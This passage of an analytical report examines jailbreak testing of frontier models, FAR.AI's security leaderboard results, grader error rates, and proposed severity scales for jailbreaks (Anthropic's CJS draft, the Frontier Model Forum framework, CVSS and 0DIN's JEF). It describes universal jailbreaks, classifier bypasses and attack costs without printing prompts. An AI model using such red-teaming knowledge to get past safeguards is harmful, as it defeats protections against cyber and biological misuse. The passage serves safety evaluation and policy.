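| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area. The technical report supports a narrower claim, because it counts an attack as universal if it works in a single area, and the expert attacks produced no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

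The leaderboard avoids one of Schneier's main complaints about contests, that nobody controls the analysis. FAR.AI knows how many attacks it ran and how it made them. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. Making the same calculation for a bounty would require assuming that its entrants are all alike.

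FAR.AI also worked without an answer key from the developers. It built its rubrics from the answers of a jailbroken Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and two outside experts reviewed each of the more technical requests. This weakens the argument that only developers can grade dangerous answers because only they have models without safeguards. But FAR.AI didn't directly check whether the answers were accurate or would have helped an attacker, so a developer could still object that some of its jailbreaks were harmless.

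### How much the leaderboard confirms

The result for Fable 5 agrees with Anthropic's verdict and is based on a definition that is easier for an attacker to meet than the one in Anthropic's footnote.

The attacks were also weaker than those a good bounty entrant would try. FAR.AI prepared them in advance and, apart from a few scripted follow-ups, didn't adapt them to the model's replies, whereas a determined person would. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because they are expensive to run, but say they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The zeros show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist cheap, widely available attacks that worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

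FAR.AI tested only conversations, so its result doesn't apply to the long agentic tasks where Anthropic said the AI Security Institute had made progress. It also tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic installed the new cyber classifier. The earlier safeguards, which Pliny, Amazon's researchers and participants in Anthropic's bounty attacked in June, might have done worse in the same test.

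The automated graders are another reason for caution. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand, and the graders' labels matched theirs 89% of the time. The graders marked 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, but they marked 23.6% of the successful ones as failures. When two people labelled the same answer, they agreed well (a kappa of 0.80), but they were experts in jailbreaks rather than weapons. None of the 600 answers came from Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

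Those misses make the 75% threshold much harder to reach. If the graders missed 23.6% of successes on every attack, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score about 76% and barely qualify. In biology they missed about a third, so a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% and fail. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because the expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. But finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is still weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the graders missed only 11.4% of successes. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted, but argue that this doesn't change how the models compare.

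FAR.AI has interests of its own. It has raised over $30 million, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. It has tested safeguards for Anthropic and attacked OpenAI's GPT-5, and it says that OpenAI and Google made fixes after hearing of its findings. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models came out best, but Google's did badly despite Google's cooperation, and the gap between zero and several hundred jailbreaks is too large to be explained by slight leniency in grading. A leaderboard that exposes weak safeguards also increases demand for outside testing, which would give FAR.AI a reason to find more jailbreaks.

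Another outside ranking had a similar result. In August, F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last. F5 is a company that sells security products, but that gives it no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over xAI.

Cisco's success against ChatGPT and Claude in July may be compatible with both rankings, though it seems to contradict them. A tester who counts a single dangerous answer will find far more failures than one who requires 54 out of 72, and the two teams may have tested different versions. Outside testers who choose their own definitions can disagree with each other as easily as with a sponsor.

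The leaderboard can't show whether a developer's safeguards have improved when both the older and newer models pass the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls the safeguards for that launch the company's "most robust yet". FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it found none of the older GPT-5.5 either. It also found none of Fable 5 or Opus 4.8.

### Where the next report would go

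When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it opened a programme on HackerOne where people can submit suspected cyber jailbreaks of the model "for our review", so HackerOne again hosts and Anthropic judges. Neither of Anthropic's two posts about the programme mentions an outside judge or a reward. Anthropic has also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and let it test the fixes, and is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

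Under these promises, officials should hear of a serious flaw sooner than they did in June. But the promises don't give researchers anyone else to appeal to if Anthropic rejects their reports, and most bounty hunters can't call the administration as Amazon could.

On 30 June Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. It has since changed the safeguards again. At launch it deliberately used a very broad biology classifier, which sent most biology requests to Opus 4.8, but it later rewrote the classifier's rules to let more harmless work through. Tests of the broad version can't show whether the narrower one is as hard to jailbreak.

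## Whether a shared severity scale removes the sponsor's discretion

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the severity scale it had promised after the dispute over Fable 5. In November the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, released a similar one. A severity rating measures how serious a jailbreak is, not whether it counts as one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers dispute the severity of reports and decide alone how quickly to fix them. With a shared scale, a developer that called a jailbreak minor would at least have to say which part of the scale supported that rating.

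### Four scores and a level

Anthropic calls its draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. To find the level, the scorer adds up points on four axes:

| Axis | What earns points | What the scorer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
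| Capability gain | Help that goes beyond the attacker's existing tools | Which tools to compare with, and whether the help would speed up an expert |
| Breadth | One technique that works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | Which tasks are really different from each other |
| Ease of weaponization | Little effort or skill needed to turn the technique into a working attack | How skilled a user to assume |
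| Discoverability | A technique that is public or easy to find | How long a stranger would take to find it |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization both concern skill, the first in hacking and the second in handling language models. A jailbreak earns more points for capability gain if it helps expert hackers than if it helps only novices. A technique that finds flaws no scanner can find, but takes a very skilled prompter to operate, scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

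Adding the points makes sense if each extra point means the risk is several times greater, because adding points on different axes then amounts to multiplying the risks. But a sum also gives points to jailbreaks that don't help an attacker. For example, a trick that anybody can find on a forum and use within a minute on a hundred hacking tasks would get points on three axes, even if a free scanner already does all those tasks better. Anthropic therefore stops scoring and assigns CJS-0 if the capability gain is zero.

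Under this rule, even a universal jailbreak can have a severity of zero. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a universal jailbreak has gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. That jailbreak would presumably do well on breadth, but it would still be CJS-0 if attackers could get equally good help from ordinary tools. The bounties described so far mostly pay for breadth, so a sponsor that adopted the scale would be paying for something different.

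Another rule limits the sponsor more directly. The sum is a floor, so the scorer may raise the level afterwards but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous in its own right, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.
- Nobody can fix the weakness soon.
- The jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other unfixed ones.

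The floor stops a developer from calculating a high severity level and then announcing a low one because of a special circumstance. It does much less to stop a developer from giving too few points in the first place, especially since a zero on one axis can decide the result by itself.

### A level that falls with time

Anthropic illustrates capability gain by imagining that somebody jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that a huge number of Java programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

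In two versions of the example, this happens in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw. The jailbreak gives the attacker something new, so it counts as more severe. In the third version, it happens today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is therefore zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in all three versions.

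Anthropic compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time of assessment. That is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it would cause trouble in a bounty, because the sponsor usually decides when to assess an entry. Suppose an entrant reports in March that she can make a model find a kind of flaw that no other model can find. In May, a rival developer releases a model that finds such flaws for anyone who asks. If the sponsor assesses her entry in June, it can honestly rate the entry CJS-0. The floor doesn't protect her, because nobody had computed a level before June.

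A sponsor could easily avoid this by rating the jailbreak as of the date of the report to set the prize, and as of the current date to plan repairs. The jailbreak would then have two ratings, which is a little untidy but fairer to the entrant.

### The Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework has much the same structure. Kumari's *Explained* lists its four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reports that a scorer gives each factor 0 to 3 points and that the Forum groups the factors under severity and likelihood. Here too, the comparison with existing tools changes over time. The Forum calls the framework Version 1.0, is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises people not to rely on it yet.

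The Forum wants developers and security researchers to have a common way of assessing jailbreaks that have already succeeded. Kumari doesn't say who would assign the official rating or how to contest it. Companies can compare findings and decide what to fix first without an official rater or an appeals process, but a bounty needs both because one rating has to determine who gets paid.

Neither scale seems to have removed the sponsor's discretion yet. Anthropic doesn't say that its HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks will pay according to the CJS level. Both scales cover only cyber jailbreaks, so the standing biological bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't use either as written.

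The companies that wrote the Forum's framework also make the products it would rate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists board members from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a firm must show it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. A small company that tests safeguards or a group of bounty hunters could hardly qualify.

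Having rivals as members has some value, since OpenAI would presumably object to a rule that made only Claude's jailbreaks look harmless. But rivals have little reason to object if the rule does the same for every developer. Outsiders can object mainly through the public comments, and the Forum decides what to do with those.

### Choosing what to compare with

Much of the sponsor's remaining discretion is in choosing the comparison tools. Anthropic's suggestions include vulnerability scanners, public collections of attack software, and fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input to see whether it breaks. Other AI models also count, at least in the Log4Shell example.

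The report that led to the restrictions on Fable 5 shows how much this choice can matter. Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce the results, which would justify a capability gain score of zero or close to it. American officials believed that the bypass gave access to the much greater abilities of Mythos, which would justify a score near the top. The two sides could have agreed on the other three axes and still reached severity ratings several levels apart.

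A shared scale wouldn't have settled that dispute, but it could have shortened it, because both sides would have seen that they disagreed mainly about one number. Katie Moussouris's objection would have remained, since she didn't think there had been a bypass to rate.

It is harder to decide whether to count a rival's model that helps attackers only after it has been jailbroken. An attacker who can cheaply jailbreak Grok 4.5, as FAR.AI did, already has access to whatever Grok can do, so a jailbreak of Claude that gives the same help adds little. But if every developer counted its rivals' jailbroken models, each could rate jailbreaks of its own model as harmless because the others can be jailbroken too. FAR.AI drew the opposite lesson from its results, subtitling *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model".

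It is not obvious whether a severity scale should count jailbroken rival models. Counting them gives a better estimate of how much one repair would reduce the danger today, but leaving them out gives each developer a reason to make repairs that would reduce the danger if the others made them too. A sponsor that pays for jailbreaks should probably leave them out, because it wants to know about its own safeguard.

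### Judging how much the help is worth

Even after choosing the tools, somebody has to judge how much better the jailbroken model is. Anthropic lowers the score for capability gain if the model mixes good answers with bad ones and the attacker needs expertise to tell them apart. A scorer can check part of this by counting how many of the flaws the model reports are real.

The top score requires output that is expert-level or significantly accelerates experts, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Measuring acceleration properly would require timing experts on the same task with and without the jailbroken model. Nobody is likely to do this for every report, so the score will usually be an educated guess, presumably made by Anthropic in its own programme.

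Discoverability would cause a different problem if prizes depended on the severity level. A technique scores zero on this axis if it takes months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That makes sense for measuring urgency, since a secret technique is less dangerous than one on a public forum, but it would create bad incentives if used to set prizes. An entrant who worked for three months and kept her technique confidential, as bounty agreements require, could earn less than someone who copied one from social media, and leaking hers could raise its score.

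The sponsor could base prizes only on capability gain and breadth, and use the full level to plan repairs. It would still have to choose the minimum level for paying a prize and the minimum level for telling the public that somebody has defeated the safeguard. If it announced only jailbreaks rated CJS-3 or above, a year with twenty CJS-2 jailbreaks would look like a year with none. The shared scale would make that announcement easier to understand if the sponsor also published the CJS-2 jailbreaks.

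### What a public score does in software security

People who want a shared scale can accept that scoring requires judgement and still argue that a public rubric lets an outsider score the same finding, so everyone can see where the two scores differ. Software companies already work this way under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates security flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when a class of security problem can't be solved, organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide what to deal with first. According to Resilient Cyber, the security industry took two decades to learn this, and AI developers are learning it in months.

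Under CVSS, the scorer answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, and a public formula turns the answers into a number. Software vendors can score flaws in their own products. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the American standards agency NIST, has long published its own scores alongside theirs.

Suppose the two score an invented flaw that lets a stranger take over a server through the internet, without a password or any mistake by a user. They agree on everything except attack complexity. The vendor thinks an attack will work only under conditions that the attacker can't control, and the database's analyst thinks it will work nearly every time. In version 3.1 of CVSS, the formula for this flaw comes down to:

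score = 5.87 + 5.05 × *c*, rounded up to one decimal place

The first number represents the damage. The value of *c* is 0.44 if the attack is complex and 0.77 if it isn't.

| | Vendor | Public database |
|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | High | Low |
| Score | 8.1 | 9.8 |
| Rating | High | Critical |

One disputed answer has moved the flaw across the 9.0 threshold between "high" and "critical". But scorers normally publish their answers in a short code next to the score, so readers can see that they disagree only about complexity. An independent engineer could then try the attack a hundred times and report how often it worked. A vendor that habitually marked down its own flaws would leave a public record of it.

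CVSS doesn't make the two scorers agree or force the vendor to adopt the higher score. In a bounty, the entrant would still need someone with the authority to award the prize. But a shared scale does prevent the sponsor from hiding a doubtful judgement in a general statement that the flaw was minor.

### Why jailbreaks are harder to rescore

Outsiders would have more trouble checking a severity score for a jailbreak than for a software vulnerability. An engineer who doubts a CVSS score can often install the old version of the software and test it. Claude and ChatGPT run on their developers' servers, so once the developer has replaced a classifier, nobody outside can test a jailbreak against the old one. The only people who saw the jailbreak work may be the developer and the entrant, who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

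Comparing two CJS scores also requires knowing which day each scorer had in mind and what tools existed then. A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself and isn't supposed to change as defenders improve their tools, so two people could score Log4Shell five years apart and reasonably expect the same result. Its base score is still 10, the maximum, even though scanners now detect it. CVSS has separate adjustments for circumstances that change.

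Circumstances also matter when a model can act on its own. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that the severity of an incident depends more on its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, than on the jailbreak technique. The same technique might make a chatbot write a few embarrassing paragraphs but lead to a serious theft when used on an agent connected to a company's files. CVSS lets customers adjust a score for their own systems, and a scale for jailbreaks might need a similar adjustment.

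Developers could solve part of the problem by publishing the four scores for each jailbreak they have fixed, the date they used and the tools they compared it with, as well as the final level. This needn't reveal the technique. Anthropic has already named some of the models it used for comparison in the Fable 5 dispute. With these details, an outsider could point out that a comparison model wasn't available on the date of the report, or that a scanner on the list doesn't detect that kind of flaw.

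A second scorer with access to the transcript could go further. NIST also houses CAISI, the government centre that tested Fable 5's safeguards, so the agency has people who could score cyber jailbreaks roughly as it scores software flaws in its database. If CAISI published its four numbers next to Anthropic's, the public could see any disagreement without seeing anything an attacker could use.

### What a biological scale would need

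The existing scales don't help with biological jailbreaks, which the largest safeguard bounties pay for. In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed papers on biosafety thresholds and on reporting tiers for biological evaluations, but no scale for biological jailbreaks.

Replacing "cyber" with "biological" in Anthropic's draft wouldn't work. The draft gives the most credit for help that is useful to experts, whereas Anthropic's biological threat model is mainly about novices. A jailbreak that guided a novice through every step might teach an experienced virologist nothing, and so score low on capability gain.

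0DIN, a bounty programme that Mozilla started for AI flaws, has a score that covers biology. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* introduces the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework and cites CVSS as its model. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, describes new modules for subjects including chemical and biological threats. Each module scores an answer from 0 to 100 points according to how much prohibited content the answer contains, and these points feed into an overall score from 0 to 10.

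The software is public, so an entrant can run it on her own transcript and compare the result with the sponsor's. That leaves the sponsor less room for judgement than the CJS scale does, because nobody has to choose comparison tools or guess how much time an expert would save. But the amount of prohibited content in an answer is a poor measure of how much the answer would help an attacker. An answer copied from an old textbook could score as well as one containing advice that a novice couldn't find anywhere else. To distinguish them, the module would need to include the details that make the second answer dangerous, and 0DIN couldn't safely publish a module containing those details.
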